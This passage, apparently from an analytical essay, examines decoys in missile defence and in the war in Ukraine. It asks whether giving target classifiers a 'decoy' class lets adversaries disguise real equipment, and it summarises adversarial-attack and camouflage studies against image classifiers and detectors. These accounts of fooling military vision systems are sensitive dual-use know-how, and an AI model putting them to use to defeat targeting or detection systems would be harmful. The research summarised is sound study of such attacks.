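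CSIS also points out that US-built defences have shot down Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures over Ukraine. This is weak evidence about balloons in space, because the Patriot system intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, where, as the physicists note, light decoys do not work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* similarly objects to citing Israel's Iron Dome, which stops much simpler, short-range rockets.

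### Combining radar and infrared

In 2012 the National Research Council published the most detailed proposal for finding the warhead in space. Its committee agreed with the critics that any practical defence would have to discriminate between warheads and other objects, and it listed anti-simulation among the countermeasures to expect. But it judged that a better design could discriminate adequately and keep the United States generally ahead of countries such as North Korea and Iran.

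In the design, high-resolution X-band radars would observe the objects for several hundred seconds while infrared sensors on an approaching kill vehicle observed them too. The defence would fire one interceptor, check the result and fire another if necessary, which uses fewer interceptors than firing them all at once. The committee complained that the Missile Defense Agency had developed radar and infrared discrimination largely separately. It also complained that it could not find anyone at the agency to show it or explain the data from some expensive past experiments.

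A small calculation shows when the combination would help. Suppose one of 20 balloons contains the warhead, so each has a 5% chance. Radar picks up a wobble in one balloon that is three times as likely if the balloon is loaded, and an infrared sensor independently finds a temperature change that is also three times as likely. If the other 19 balloons give no evidence either way, the odds for this one become

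(1/19) × 3 × 3 = 9/19

which is a probability of about 32%. Neither clue identifies the warhead, but together they tell the defence where to shoot first. If a loaded balloon and an empty one produce exactly the same readings, however, both factors are 1 and the chance stays at 5%, no matter how many sensors the defence adds.

Sessler and colleagues thought that the attacker could remove every difference the sensors could observe, but the National Research Council expected enough small differences to remain if the right sensors watched together for long enough. The Council's committee had seen classified material, which Sessler's 2000 panel had not, and put some of its analysis in a classified annex that outsiders cannot check. The committee cautioned that its approach was "by no means a certain solution" and that there was "no unequivocal answer" to whether a defence can work against countermeasures.

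Collina's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense* quotes an email in which Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, called discrimination "the Holy Grail" and accused the Missile Defense Agency of having "only pretend solutions". Coyle later joined the American Physical Society's study group, so his view is not independent of the group's.

The Pentagon chose to improve the existing system in steps rather than adopt the full design. One step was a large new radar in Alaska for telling objects apart. It can track several missiles at once for long periods, but it works at a longer wavelength than X-band and shows less detail. The American Physical Society wrote in 2025 that the system still lacked continuous X-band coverage and had limited ability to combine data from radars and the kill vehicle's sensors. It added that firing interceptors in sequence helps little if the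 defence cannot tell whether its first shot hit a warhead or a balloon.

### Intercepting before the balloons are out

A defence could avoid the balloons by destroying the missile while its engines are still burning, but it would have very little time. The physicists estimate that a ground-, sea- or air-based interceptor would usually have to start within about 500 km of where it would hit the missile, and less than a minute after the defence detected the launch. Interceptors in orbit could get close enough, but most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. By their estimate, a defence would need at least 1,600 orbiting interceptors to counter a single North Korean solid-fuel missile, and about 16,000 to counter ten launched almost together.

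The defender may have another chance just after the engines stop, while the missile is still releasing its warheads and decoys. The National Research Council notes that the section carrying them is easier to detect and track than the objects it releases, and that hitting it early could destroy some of those objects before they spread out. A sensor that watched the release might also show which balloon received the heavy object. However, the attacker influences how long this phase lasts, and it can be extremely short. The committee concluded that even early interception in space would come too late to avoid the need for discrimination.

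This part of the argument has become more important with Golden Dome, the missile shield President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the programme will focus first on defending against surprise attacks on US leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The programme's head puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that did everything in Trump's order.

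Supporters of the programme do not generally claim that decoys are easy to handle. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* says North Korean or Iranian countermeasures may one day be as sophisticated as those of Russia or China, and backs a layer of defences in space. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, call Golden Dome "the right program" and argue that only sensors and interceptors in orbit can engage early enough. They also warn that software would have to sort missiles from decoys and debris in seconds, with no time for a person to approve each shot. There would then be no time to correct the software if it mistook a warhead for a decoy.

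*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that even the narrower first goal is too ambitious. A limited attack could involve a dozen or more missiles and tens of warheads with sophisticated countermeasures. Lamb and Grego do not expect the ground-based system to handle more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years. They led the American Physical Society's study, so they are applying the same judgement to a new programme. No published test settles the matter, and the contractors' ground tests covered propulsion and data links, not finding a disguised warhead.

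### What changes on the ground

Much of what makes the balloon disguise convincing in space is missing on the ground. A warhead's weight does not show in space, but a tank weighs tens of tonnes and leaves deep tracks in soft soil, which may lead to the supposed dummy. Wind can shake an inflatable launcher while a real one beside it stays still. A warhead is also inactive while it coasts, whereas a tank crew has to run the engine, bring in fuel and eventually drive or shoot, all of which produce heat or movement that a dummy normally lacks.

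An army also has more time to look than a missile defence, which has less than an hour and sees the balloons once. The army can photograph the same field for weeks, compare the pictures and send a drone close enough to record a vehicle's shape instead of a point of light. A mistake also does less harm. One missed warhead can destroy a city, so a missile defence can hardly risk ignoring any balloon it is unsure about. An army that misses one tank may get another chance to hit it, so it can accept some misses in order to waste fewer missiles on dummies.

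Variety is also useful in ground decoys. If every dummy tank came from the same mould, a classifier could learn a narrow decoy class, and a real tank would have to match it closely. Dummies of many kinds force the designers to broaden the class, which makes it easier for a real vehicle to fit. Tests of ground classifiers can also share the weakness of the intercept tests, since a classifier can score very well on decoys its designers chose without ever having faced a real vehicle disguised as a decoy.

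On the ground, the closest equivalent to a warhead disguised as a balloon decoy is equipment that can stay cold and still, as the real guns at Munassib did for a day, while the enemy sees it only briefly and from far away.

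## The case that a reject class adds little to what adversaries could already do

A warhead hidden in a balloon would trouble even a missile defence that had no category for decoys, because the defence would run out of interceptors. On the ground, too, a "decoy" class may add little to what armies could already do, since disguise is much older than recognition software. Earlier examples include dazzle paint on warships and the canvas lorries of El Alamein.

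### Every detector already dismisses things

Software that looks for tanks must be able to report that there are none. The 1993 Lincoln Laboratory system had no decoy class, yet it missed 30 of every 100 camouflaged vehicles, 25 of them before they reached the classifier. If designers later divide the objects such software ignores into "decoy", "wreck" and "background", a tank among them is no safer than before.

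An adversary doesn't need a named reject class to choose a disguise either. Hémez (2021) mentions in *To Survive, Deceive* that the Taiwanese army experimented with making an infantry fighting vehicle look like a crane to blend into a city. People searching for armoured vehicles ignore cranes without being trained to.

The argument is easier to check with a cost on each route. Let c(B) be what it costs an adversary to make a tank pass for background, and c(D) what it costs to make it pass for a decoy, counting lost mobility and the risk of failure as well as money. The adversary takes the cheaper route, so

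cost of being ignored = min[c(B), c(D)]

Without a decoy class, the cost of being ignored is c(B), the cost of passing for background. If passing for background costs $5,000 and passing for a decoy costs $20,000, adding the class does not change that cost. If the two figures are reversed, adding the class cuts it from $20,000 to $5,000. The view that a reject class adds little therefore assumes that passing for a decoy costs no less than passing for background.

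One reason to doubt this is that decoys, unlike trees, are built to resemble tanks. The real tank that scored 4 for tank and 3 for decoy needed just over one more point to pass for a decoy. If its background score were 0, it would need more than four points to pass for background. Designers also tend to add a decoy class because the software has been misclassifying decoys as tanks. The new class then covers some of what used to count as "tank", as well as some of what the software already ignored.

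But a classifier's scores don't measure how hard it is to disguise equipment in the field. A change that is small in an image may be very hard to make to a forty-tonne vehicle that has to keep working. Laboratory experiments can measure how easily an image ends up in the reject class, but the premise could still hold for real vehicles if disguising them is hard enough in practice.

### The cost of attacking every decoy

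Leaving out the decoy class also costs money, because weapons get spent on decoys. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that Reaktyvna Poshta, a Ukrainian volunteer group, makes plywood copies of the M777 howitzer for $500 to $600 each. Russia often attacks them with Lancet drones, which cost about $35,000 each, as much as 58 to 70 copies. The group says one copy has survived hits from at least 14 Lancets, which would have cost about $490,000.

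The BBC also reports that at least half of some weapon types in Ukraine are fakes. Suppose an army finds 100 real guns and 100 fake ones and sends one Lancet drone at everything it takes for a gun. Without a decoy class in its classifier, it uses 200 drones. With one that recognises 80% of the fakes but wrongly dismisses 10% of the real guns, it sends 90 drones at real guns and 20 at fakes, 110 in all. The table shows the number of drones used for each real gun attacked, and how that number changes if there are more fakes.

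| Fakes per real gun | Without a decoy class | With a decoy class |
|---|---|---|
| One | $70,000 | $43,000 |
| Three | $140,000 | $58,000 |

The error rates are invented, so the table illustrates the argument but is not evidence about any real classifier. In the first row, the reject class saves 90 drones and lets ten guns escape. That is a good trade for an army that is short of drones and can find more guns, but a worse one for an army with plenty of drones and few targets. The trade-off also changes if the enemy can deliberately raise the 10% error rate.

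Decoys are just as common in the air. Russia sends foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones along with its armed Shaheds, and fits the decoys with a lens that strengthens their radar reflection. Édouard Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) puts their price below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and has since founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys.

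The Ukrainian air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, once told the BBC that the mix was "fifty-fifty". In October 2025 he put decoys at 40%, as Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* reports. Later counts are more detailed:

| Period | Drones launched | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% |
| October 2026 | Over 8,740 | Perhaps a quarter |
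| 22–28 November 2026 | Over 1,960 | At most about 43% |

The December figures come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), and the April figures from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Nobody published a share for October, so the estimate compares the air force's total, quoted in Rushton's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (2026), with the 6,473 Shahed-type drones reported in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. The two counts may classify drones differently, and some of the remainder may have been armed. The November ceiling follows from the 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds reported in h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада*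 (2026).

The share of decoys varies widely around its monthly average. By Anokhin's count, more than half of 653 drones on the night of 5 December 2025 were decoys, while in smaller, targeted raids the armed share can reach 80%. Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026) reports Ihnat as saying in November 2026 that jet-powered drones made up 95% of the total on some days. Few of the drones could have been decoys on those days.

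If Ukraine had fired one $500,000 missile at each of the 2,066 decoys of December 2025, it would have spent about $1 billion in a month. Ukraine has responded partly by making each shot cheaper. Its Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so one Sting per decoy would have cost about $5 million in total, and each Sting might have cost no more than the decoy it destroyed. A defence with enough cheap interceptors could shoot at everything and would not need a decoy class, so the economic argument for having one is strongest where shots are expensive or scarce.

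### What decoys have done to the hunt for Patriots

Ukraine's Patriot batteries, its main protection against ballistic missiles, also use decoys. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, see the decoys' effect in Russia's claims. Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and later claimed up to five more, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* makes a similar point about HIMARS rocket launchers, of which Russia claimed to have destroyed 44 by mid-2022, when Ukraine had received 16.

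These totals show that the claims were wrong but don't explain why. Crews may have hit decoys, but officials also have reasons to exaggerate, and a claim of one "system" might refer to a single launcher. Alexander and Burlison's other point does not depend on the totals. Even if analysts recognise a decoy when they review the footage, the attack has already taken up their time and given the real battery a chance to fire or move.

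A US Army simulation from the late 1980s is old but gives a more controlled comparison. It pitted 28 tanks against a Soviet tank regiment, and Hémez reports that the 28-tank force lost 18.3% fewer tanks when it had decoys. More than one decoy per tank brought no further benefit, and four per tank could backfire because the trick became obvious. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* repeats a stronger claim, that three decoys per real object raise the enemy's use of munitions by 70%, but its only source is a newspaper article.

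Hémez expects automation to make realistic decoys more useful, because they can supply every signal an algorithm is built to detect, and the algorithm lacks a human operator's doubts. Adding a decoy class is one way to build in some of that doubt. But Maurin hypothesizes that even a decoy the software rejects may first use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

All this is a reason to want a decoy class. It leaves open how easily an adversary could exploit one.

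### The burdens of a disguise

A working tank moves, heats up, transmits and fires, so a disguise that lasted through all of this would have to cover more than the tank's appearance, and it might slow the tank or hinder the crew. This is common sense rather than a test result, but it makes c(D) larger than a comparison of images would suggest.

The price of a disguise is probably a smaller obstacle than the limits it places on what a tank can do. In 2021, Hémez put the price of a decoy tank that imitates several kinds of signature at €30,000 to €150,000. Even a €150,000 disguise would add less than 1% to the price of a French Leclerc tank, which France's national audit court estimated at €15.9 million in 2001.

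Patriot crews face an unusually clear version of this trade-off, because a battery can look like a decoy only while it is not defending anything. According to the Modern War Institute article, Ukrainian crews strictly limit their radar transmissions, which makes silent decoys more believable. This should also make a silent real battery easier to mistake for a decoy. But the battery has to switch on its radar to engage a missile, and firing shows that it is real.

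A disguise that protects a howitzer only while it waits may still be worth a lot, because a howitzer spends far more time waiting than firing. The disguise could keep it from being destroyed for weeks. Ordinary camouflage has the same limits, since a tank under a net must also come out to fight. The burdens of the disguise support the view that a reject class adds little, but only where looking like a decoy is harder than hiding.

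As decoys improve, classifiers may also reject fewer of them. The BBC describes Russian dummy soldiers with heating wire under their jackets, and Hémez points to remote-controlled vehicle targets that an army could adapt as moving decoys. If decoys are warm and can move, those traits no longer prove that a vehicle is real, and designers would have fewer flaws they could use to recognise a decoy.

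### When the enemy notices

A camouflage net can hide a tank regardless of which decoys the enemy knows about, but a tank disguised as a particular inflatable decoy is safe only while the enemy keeps ignoring that decoy. Once one of these apparent decoys opens fire, the enemy can start attacking everything of that type or retrain its software on the new example.

Maurin makes the corresponding argument about ordinary decoys. He writes that a new fake may work during its first exposure, but "a system trained on confirmed examples will label a known fake ...". He founded a decoy company and has an interest in decoys working, so this concession is somewhat more credible than a claim in their favor would be, but it is still untested. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". In January 2025 he observed a fake radio call bring two Russian soldiers out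 of a bunker, which is evidence about people rather than classifiers.

Even if the enemy notices that its software has been ignoring a real tank, the simplest remedy is expensive. It can go back to attacking everything that looks like the inflatable, which would defeat the disguise but also waste weapons on inflatables again. In the example with equal numbers of real and fake guns, the cost per real gun would rise from $43,000 back to $70,000. An adversary that makes both the decoys and the disguises can also change them together.

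In November 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that Russia had enlarged the Gerbera decoy into an attack drone, the Gerbera-2, with a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km, as Rushton reports. Software trained to dismiss Gerberas might also dismiss the Gerbera-2, although its larger size could give it away. Rushton mentions no such case, and Ihnat had already warned in 2025 that ordinary Gerberas can carry explosives, so Ukrainian crews had good reason not to ignore them. The Gerbera-2 is still a problem for the premise that a decoy class is no easier to reach than background, because Russia could make an armed drone that resembled a Gerbera by enlarging the original design, while an armed drone can hardly pass for empty sky.

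## Experiments that push known objects into rejection

If a decoy class is easy to reach, fairly small changes to a known object should be enough to get it rejected. Researchers can test this on a computer and compare the effort needed to get the object rejected with the effort needed to get it misidentified as something else. Most have directly changed the pixels of ordinary photographs. An attacker with a copy of a neural network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise or lower a given score. Thousands of barely noticeable changes can then add up to a large change in the output. Nobody can repaint a tank to control every pixel of its image in an enemy's camera, so these experiments are better evidence about how a network's categories border one another than about how well a disguise would work in the field.

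### False novelty and false familiarity

In 2023, Enevoldsen and colleagues made an early direct comparison using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. Their network was trained to recognize 20 of the categories, and the other 180 served as unknown objects. It had no named reject class, only a familiarity score (the largest logit).

A false novelty attack changes an image of a known object so that the score drops and the object seems unknown, which is what a disguised tank needs. A false familiarity attack raises the score of an unknown object so that the system accepts it, which is what an ordinary decoy needs. To measure the damage, the researchers used a figure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one:

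AUROC = P[S(known) > S(unknown)]

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value near 0 means the ranking is reversed, so known objects look less familiar than unknown ones.

| Attack | One-step version | Iterative version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| False novelty | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| False familiarity | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The one-step version calculates all the pixel changes once, while the iterative version makes small changes and recalculates after each. The one-step figures are not quite comparable, because the false familiarity attack could change each pixel by up to 0.07 and the false novelty attack by only 0.04. Both iterative attacks had a limit of 0.07, and false familiarity was still the stronger, as the researchers had expected. But false novelty was also effective, since an altered known image scored below an unknown image about 94% of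 the time after that attack.

All these attacks assumed that the attacker knew which images showed known objects and altered only the useful ones. When the attacker didn't know and altered every image the same way, the result reversed, and false novelty damaged the ranking more than false familiarity did. False familiarity attacks raised the scores of known and unknown objects together, so the known ones mostly stayed ahead. False novelty attacks lowered the scores of known objects more than those of unknown ones, presumably because the known objects had more familiar features to lose.

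The first set of results applies to an army that disguises its own tanks, because the army knows they are tanks. The second set better fits a hacker who tampers with a whole camera feed.

AUROC also doesn't measure performance at a fixed threshold, which a working system uses. The one-step false familiarity attack pushed the typical score above 99% of the original scores, so almost any fixed threshold would have accepted those images, even where the ranking of scores was preserved. The one-step false novelty attack never pushed the typical score into the lowest 1% of the original scores, so a system with a very lenient threshold would have kept many of the altered objects. The experiment also covers only one collection of photographs and one network design.

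### When the network has a class for rejects

Researchers who add a named reject class to a network mostly do so as a defence, hoping that altered images will be assigned to it instead of to a wrong class. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) describes a classifier that learns to label altered images NULL, with a probability that grows with the size of the alteration. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) calls the extra class a "dustbin" and assumes that attackers will want to avoid it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) counts an attack on such a classifier as successful only if the label is wrong and is not the null class.

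By that rule, an attack counts as a failure if the software rejects a real tank as a decoy. The rule makes sense for a cheque reader that passes doubtful cheques to a clerk, but it means that many published success rates leave out the error that matters most for a target classifier.

In *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces*, Roos (2020) trained networks to read handwritten digits, with an eleventh "null" class for anything that was not a digit. The training examples for the null class were random noise, blends of two digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. The networks still read about 99% of normal digits correctly. Roos then altered digits until they fooled an ordinary network, and tested the null-class networks on them. The best of these networks almost never gave a wrong digit. They put nearly all the altered images in the null class, including many that a person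 could easily read.

Roos reasonably counts these rejections as a successful defence, but in a target classifier they would be misses. The ordinary network most often began to misread a digit when the pixels changed by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best networks with a null class rejected nearly everything changed by more than 0.1. So causing a rejection took perhaps half as much change as causing a misreading, even though the attack was not aimed at rejection.

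Roos's experiment comes closer than the others to comparing the same task with and without a reject class, and it supports the view that a reject class makes misses easier to cause. However, Roos chose null examples that filled the space around the digits, so almost any change to a digit led into the null class. A class trained on three or four kinds of inflatable tank would fill far less of the space around a real tank, and most random changes to the tank would not lead into that class.

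Bendale and Boult's OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a classifier without needing examples of unknown objects. It stores the average pattern of scores (logits) for each known class and shifts probability to "unknown" when an object's pattern lies far from that average. A photograph of a hammerhead shark, for instance, normally also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales. In one of their examples, nearly invisible changes to a hammerhead photograph made a network call it a scuba diver, but OpenMax rejected the image because the rest of the pattern was wrong for a scuba diver. They point out that an attacker who wants to avoid rejection has to keep the scores of 999 other classes in proportion. By the same reasoning, causing a rejection should be much easier, because the attacker only has to spoil the pattern.

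Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax, but they aimed for known classes rather than "unknown". They took eight photographs of known objects and tried to get each one classified as each of the 999 other classes. Attacks that raised the score of the chosen class succeeded in 65% to 91% of cases, depending on the photograph, compared with at least 99% against the same network without OpenMax. Some of the failures may have been classified as "unknown", which an army would count as a success, but they did not report how many.

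Attacks that instead imitated the average patterns OpenMax stores succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases. This somewhat supports the worry about decoy classes, since an army knows what its own decoys typically look like.

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of both directions. It tested attacks on seven systems trained to recognise ten categories of small photographs, with unknown images taken from six other collections, including house numbers and textures. The attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3% of the brightness range. The table shows three of the systems, with AUROC as a percentage averaged over the six collections. "Hardened" means that the network's training included attacked images.

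| System | No attack | Known objects pushed into rejection | Unknown objects passed off as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OE: no named reject class, not hardened | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| ATOM: named reject class, hardened against false familiarity only | 97 | 9 | 65 |
| HALO: no named reject class, hardened both ways | 91 | 78 | 80 |

ATOM's score falls from 97 to 9 when the attacker pushes known objects into its named reject class, and only to 65 in the other direction. This gap more likely comes from ATOM's training than from the reject class itself, since OE has no such class and does even worse. The training prepared ATOM for decoys that pass as targets, but not for targets that pass as decoys. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found the same thing in a very small artificial example, where training against one kind of attack gave no real protection against the other.

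The five systems with some protection in both directions were all slightly weaker against false novelty, by about 2 to 6 points on average, and none of them had a class trained specifically on decoys. ATOM's lopsided result is probably more useful to designers. People who add a reject class because decoys keep getting through will test whether decoys still get through, but may never test whether someone can push a tank into that class.

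### Making detectors report nothing

An object detector has to find the objects in a scene as well as name them, so an attacker can also try a hiding attack, in which the object stays in plain view but the detector doesn't report it. Many detectors have a "background" class for regions where they find no object, and this class is much broader than any decoy class.

Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, tried to make five well-known detectors either miss an object or give it a randomly chosen wrong label. They sampled 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes for each combination of detector, attack and number of steps. Hiding the object succeeded more often than mislabelling it on all five detectors. They had predicted this because the background class contains everything without a label of its own, which makes it "a large portion of the input space". Unusually,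 their attacks altered a different object nearby, so that the attacker could deny having meant to hide the target.

This supports the view that background is already the easiest place to hide and that a decoy class adds little. But "decoy" is not a random label for a tank, since decoys are built to resemble real equipment. Li and Shafto also checked whether a wrong label was easier to obtain if the detector already gave it a higher probability. It was easier for one detector, harder for another, and not clearly different for the other three.

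In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the attacker altered the whole image, including the target. The results are in mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its reports are right.

| Detector | No attack | Hiding | Likeliest wrong label | Least likely wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
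| YOLOv3 | 83 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| SSD300 | 76 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Every attack made the detector nearly useless. Hiding objects did the most damage to YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN but the least to SSD300, so it is not always the easiest error to cause. Chow and colleagues also counted how often an object received the exact label the attacker chose. They succeeded for fewer than 80% of objects when they chose the least likely label, and did better with the most likely wrong one. This fits the idea that a tank should be easy to push into a decoy class, but it fits less well with the mixed results from Li and Shafto. The difference may come from altering the target itself instead of its neighbour, but nobody has settled this.

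All these attackers had access to the network they were attacking, which mattered a great deal. A general attack built for the YOLOv3 network cut that network's score from 83 to below 1, but the same altered images only cut SSD300's score from 76 to 73. An army that doesn't know which detector the enemy uses should expect results closer to those for SSD300, unless its disguise changes features that every detector relies on, such as the outline of a gun barrel.

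### Military vehicles and physical tests

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), of the Dutch defence laboratory TNO, tested the hiding attack on military images in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun and a pickup truck, at distances from 1 to 4.5 km. They trained separate detectors for daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light, then designed a faint pattern against each detector using only two of the vehicles. When they laid each pattern over the matching video of the other seven, the detector's average precision fell by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in night-time infrared and 75% in visible light. For the T-72 in daytime infrared, it fell from 0.79 to zero. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

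The patterns were much less effective outside the conditions they were made for. When van Lier and colleagues moved a pattern to a different sensor or time of day, precision fell by only 2% to 42%, which is encouraging for a defender who watches the same vehicle with two sensors.

The video showed real vehicles, but the attacker disguised them digitally. This required a copy of the detector and a way to tamper with the camera feed, so it was a cyberattack rather than camouflage. The TNO researchers note that a detector that suddenly reports no people or vehicles could make its operators suspicious. Real tanks displayed as decoys might arouse less suspicion, because the operators would still see the number of objects they expected.

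Camouflage requires the attacker to change the vehicle itself. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory measured how much less effective an attack is when the change has to be practical. They applied patterns to computer-generated cars and placed the cars in aerial images.

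| Change to the car | Success in hiding it |
|---|---|
| Pattern with no practical limits | 70% |
| Most practical pattern: few colours, coarse blocks, windows left clear | 45% |
| Random pattern | 20% |
| Changed shape, no pattern | 79% |

The success rate counts cars that the detector found before the change and missed after it, minus those it missed before and found after. The random pattern's 20% suggests that part of the practical pattern's effect came simply from repainting the car. Changing the car's shape worked best, but it took large deformations that would be expensive and make the car hard to drive. The detectors were also trained on synthetic images and were mediocre on real ones, so a good military detector might be harder to fool.

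Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did no field test. They cite earlier physical tests in which Du and colleagues placed patches on and beside real cars, but they judged the patches on the cars too small to work at the resolution of their own aerial images. The patches beside the cars limited the cars' mobility, which could be acceptable for a gun that stays in one place for weeks but not for a tank on the move.

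More recent work has moved further towards physical objects, but mostly at small scale. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests in a driving simulator and on 1:24-scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns that resemble existing camouflage, which would make them less conspicuous to people, but it explicitly does not claim that they work in the physical world.

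The best results with full-size objects come from clothing. In *AdvTiles* (2026), patterned clothes hid people from a detector more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, indoors and outdoors, while ordinary camouflage clothes had almost no effect. So a physical pattern can keep working as the viewpoint changes, which was difficult to achieve with earlier designs. However, a person in a patterned jacket is a much easier test than a muddy tank viewed by a drone from 1 km away, possibly in infrared, where printed colours may not show.

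*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) comes closest to disguise as clutter. Its method restyles a vehicle to match a chosen part of its surroundings or the whole scene. In a physical test with a very small sample, the researchers projected the images onto 3D-printed scenes and photographed them, and the detector missed every vehicle. That result partly reflects the detector's confidence threshold. In one of the two image sets, some vehicles still scored up to about 0.71, but the detector ignored anything below 0.806. A lower threshold might have kept some of them, but with more false alarms.

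These patterns would have little effect on radar, because a radar image depends mainly on shape and material. But designers have worked most explicitly with confusers in radar recognition. Flynn and colleagues measured how well software rejects real confusers and how many targets it loses in the process, but they did not alter a target to resemble a confuser. An older radar system labeled the T-72 with fuel drums "unknown" in 15% of images, which shows that a modest physical change can cause rejection by accident. A deliberate change would presumably cause more rejections, but those tests can't show how many more.

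### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies disguised a real vehicle as a known decoy. The detectors in the camouflage studies had no decoy label, and the reject-class studies used digits and photographs. An army may have tested such a disguise in secret. A published test would do more to settle the argument than another attack on photographs.

The trial would need two versions of the same classifier, one trained with a decoy class and one without, and otherwise trained on the same images. Both would look at plain vehicles, vehicles disguised as decoys, vehicles under ordinary camouflage of similar cost, and actual decoys. The team that made the disguises should know the decoys well but have no access to the classifier, as would be likely in a war. If M is the share of real vehicles that a classifier misses, whether it calls them decoys or background or does not detect them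 at all, then the misses that the adversary gains from the decoy class are

[M(disguised, with class) − M(plain, with class)] − [M(disguised, without class) − M(plain, without class)]

In an invented example, a classifier with a decoy class misses 10% of plain vehicles and 40% of disguised ones. Without the decoy class, it misses 5% and 15%. The disguise therefore adds 30 points to the miss rate with the class and 10 without it, and subtracting the 10 from the 30 leaves 20 points due to the class. Without this subtraction, the experimenters would blame the decoy class for misses that the disguise would have caused anyway.

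Testing vehicles under ordinary camouflage would show whether making a vehicle look like a decoy is cheaper than hiding it, which can't be determined from photographs. Testing actual decoys would show how many missiles the reject class keeps from being wasted.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one with reasonable confidence takes about 200 independent observations of each kind, and frames from a one-minute video of a single tank are not independent. The experimenters would need several vehicles, sites and kinds of weather. They would also need more than one sensor, because TNO's patterns carried over badly from one sensor to another. A cheaper first step would be to measure how much an image of a tank has to change before a classifier calls it a decoy, a truck or background. After the field trial, they could retrain the classifier on the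 disguised vehicles and test it on new disguises to see how long the adversary's advantage lasts.

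## What disguised vehicles and aircraft have achieved in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is closer to that missing trial than any laboratory test. Both armies disguise full-size equipment, search for the other's with software as well as people, and change their methods when the enemy does. But nobody controls the conditions, and neither army publishes how many real targets it misses. Outside research is also scarce. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) found only a handful of studies of deception among the tens of thousands of published reports on the war's lessons.

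Most of the evidence is photographs, soldiers' accounts and drone footage that one side chose to release. Some of it concerns equipment that soldiers have altered so that software may not recognize it, and some concerns real weapons that could pass for fakes or wrecks. Other reports describe dummies placed so close to real weapons that the enemy may overlook the weapons.

### Tyres and stripes

Around August 2023, Russia began covering some of its bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres. A satellite photograph from that month shows tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base. Newdick (2026) writes in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the defence news site The War Zone was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find their targets by image matching. Such a weapon compares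 its camera image with stored pictures of the target, and a poor match may keep it from locking on.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI models and their data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick, who writes for The War Zone, treats this as confirmation of the site's theory. Her remark is good evidence for the narrower claim that tyres cause trouble for software, since someone in her job would probably have known of tests. But she gave no miss rate and no example of a Ukrainian missile that failed to find a bomber. Her remark also doesn't establish the Russians' reasons for using the tyres, which they may have hoped would stop some fragments as well.

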